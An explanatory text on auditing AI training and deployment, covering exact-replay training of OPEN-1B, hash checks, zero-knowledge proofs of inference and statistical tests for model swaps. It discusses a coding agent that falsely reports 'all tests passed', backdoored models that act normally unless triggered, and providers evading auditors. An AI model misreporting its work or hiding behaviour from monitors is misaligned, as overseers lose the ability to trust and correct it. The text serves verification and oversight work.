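### Why ordinary training does not repeat exactly

Computers round numbers after almost every calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. Take a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

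- (1000 + 4) + 4: the sum in brackets is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding 4 again gives 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the sum in brackets is 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010.

Real chips keep more digits, but training involves enormous numbers of additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different processors split it differently. The resulting weights differ slightly, and the difference grows because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. Many programs have a "deterministic" setting that makes a calculation repeatable on one machine, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of processor.

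Some chips also treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, and each type of chip generates random numbers in its own way. With ordinary software, changing the number of processors changes the order of the training data.

Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B to remove all these differences. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and makes every chip treat tiny numbers as zero, because Apple's chips do. It calculates each random number from a starting value and a position, so the number of processors doesn't affect the result. The order of the training text doesn't depend on the hardware either. They used this software to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 48 Nvidia H100 processors about a month.

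### Auditing OPEN-1B, and what exactness cost

An auditor loads a saved state and the training data, repeats a step on an ordinary computer, and compares the hash of the result with the published one. The two hashes must match exactly, so no one can hide a change within a margin of error. Donaghy and colleagues used the same check during training, when engineering problems forced them to restart the run several times. Each time, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

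The certainty applies only to steps that someone has checked. The run had 80,957 steps, and repeating them all on a single H100 would take roughly two and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many independent auditors to check different steps. If one step were false and they checked 10,000 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of missing it.

Exact reproducibility made training much slower. On the full cluster, a well-optimised conventional program ran 5.2 times as fast, not counting the hashes that OPEN-1B computed at every step. With hashing included, the published speeds give a ratio of about 6.7, though Gensyn expects to greatly reduce the computation hashing needs. To limit the slowdown, the developers used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculations. By the end of training, the model's log-perplexity differed by about 0.2 from that of a conventional 16-bit version, and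 was presumably worse.

Nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model, and at a similar ratio the extra cost would be enormous. A commercial developer would also refuse to publish all its data, although it could let an auditor repeat selected steps on the developer's servers. OPEN-1B covers only pretraining. To repeat reinforcement learning exactly, an auditor would also have to reproduce every attempt, every result from the model's tools and every grader's judgment. The RepOps software behind the exact arithmetic is proprietary, so auditors who can't inspect it have to trust a program from Gensyn, the company whose claims they are checking.

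A perfect replay shows that the declared data and code produced the weights, but not that the data is harmless. An auditor who replayed the training of the student model that favored owls would confirm that its data consisted of number lists, but still wouldn't know why the model favored them.

### Checking which model is running

Customers also need to know that the company answers them with the audited weights. Donaghy and colleagues complain that providers can downgrade a paying subscriber's model, and cite an Anthropic help page on why Claude switched models during a conversation with Fable 5.

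A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of the audited weights. When it returns an answer y to a request x, it could attach a proof that it has weights θ with the published hash and that running them on x gives y. The customer's computer can check the proof without receiving the weights. In principle the proof could also cover a probe's score, so an auditor would know that the score was correct without seeing any activations.

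The obstacle is that the developer has to turn every calculation in the network into a form that the proof system can handle, which takes far more computation than producing the answer. The developer could instead commit to every answer and prove only a few, which would take less computation. The customer would select these afterwards, so the developer could not know in advance which answers it would have to prove. Even then, a proof would show only which model produced an answer, so it would still be valid if the audited model falsely reported "all tests passed".

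Statistical tests are much cheaper and don't need the developer's cooperation. During the audit, the auditor asks the model the same question many times and records how often it gives each answer. Later she asks the deployed model. Suppose the audited model picked 7 in 40% of replies when she asked for a number from 1 to 10, and the deployed one picks it in 31% of 500 replies. If the model had not changed, the standard error would be

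√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The gap is about four times that, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. But a new system prompt or sampling setting could also cause it, so she needs to know whether either changed before accusing anyone of swapping the weights. The test can also miss a swap. A model with a backdoor may behave exactly like the audited one except when the trigger is in its input, and a provider that recognises the auditor's account could send her requests to the audited version.

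### An audit with false statements in it

Suppose an auditor examines the coding agent. The developer gives her a list of training datasets, one checkpoint, and the text and activation logs of 1,000 sessions. The developer says that these are all the sessions from one day, and that a probe found no session in which the model reported success while its activations represented the tests as having failed.

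An auditor who has only one checkpoint and a list of dataset names can't repeat any of the training, so she has to ask for the data, the training code and some earlier checkpoints. She can check the logged activations straight away, because running the checkpoint on the same text should reproduce them apart from small rounding differences. If they don't match, either someone has edited the log or the activations came from another model.

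The table shows how she could discover five possible falsehoods.

| False statement | Would catch it | Would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The data list is complete (the developer omitted a dataset of false success reports) | Exact replay of a step that used the dataset; proof-of-learning, if the effect exceeds the tolerance | Memorisation tests on the listed data; hashes; tests of the deployed model |
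| The model trained on a listed honesty dataset (it never did) | Memorisation tests; exact replay | A hash of the dataset |
| Customers use this checkpoint (they use another) | Zero-knowledge proofs for live answers; statistical tests, if the models differ enough | Any replay of training |
| The activations are genuine (someone edited them) | Recomputing them from the checkpoint and text | Training replay; statistical tests of the deployed model |
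| The log contains every session (12 are missing) | Comparison with records outside the developer's control | Recomputing activations; zero-knowledge proofs for the sessions supplied |

The selective log is the hardest to catch with calculations alone, because every entry in it is true. The developer could have made later deletions detectable by giving each session a hash that also depends on the previous one:

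cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, sessionᵢ)

If the developer sends the latest value to an outsider every hour, it can't remove a session afterwards without changing all the values that follow. But this doesn't help if the developer never entered the session.

The auditor can also ask customers. The programmer's employer has its own copy of the session in which two tests failed, so she can look for that session in the developer's log. She doesn't need records from every customer. If customers with their own records account for a fifth of all sessions, the chance that they hold at least one of the 12 missing ones is

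1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

This assumes that the developer doesn't know which customers keep records. A developer that does know could choose to leave out only the sessions that nobody else has a record of.
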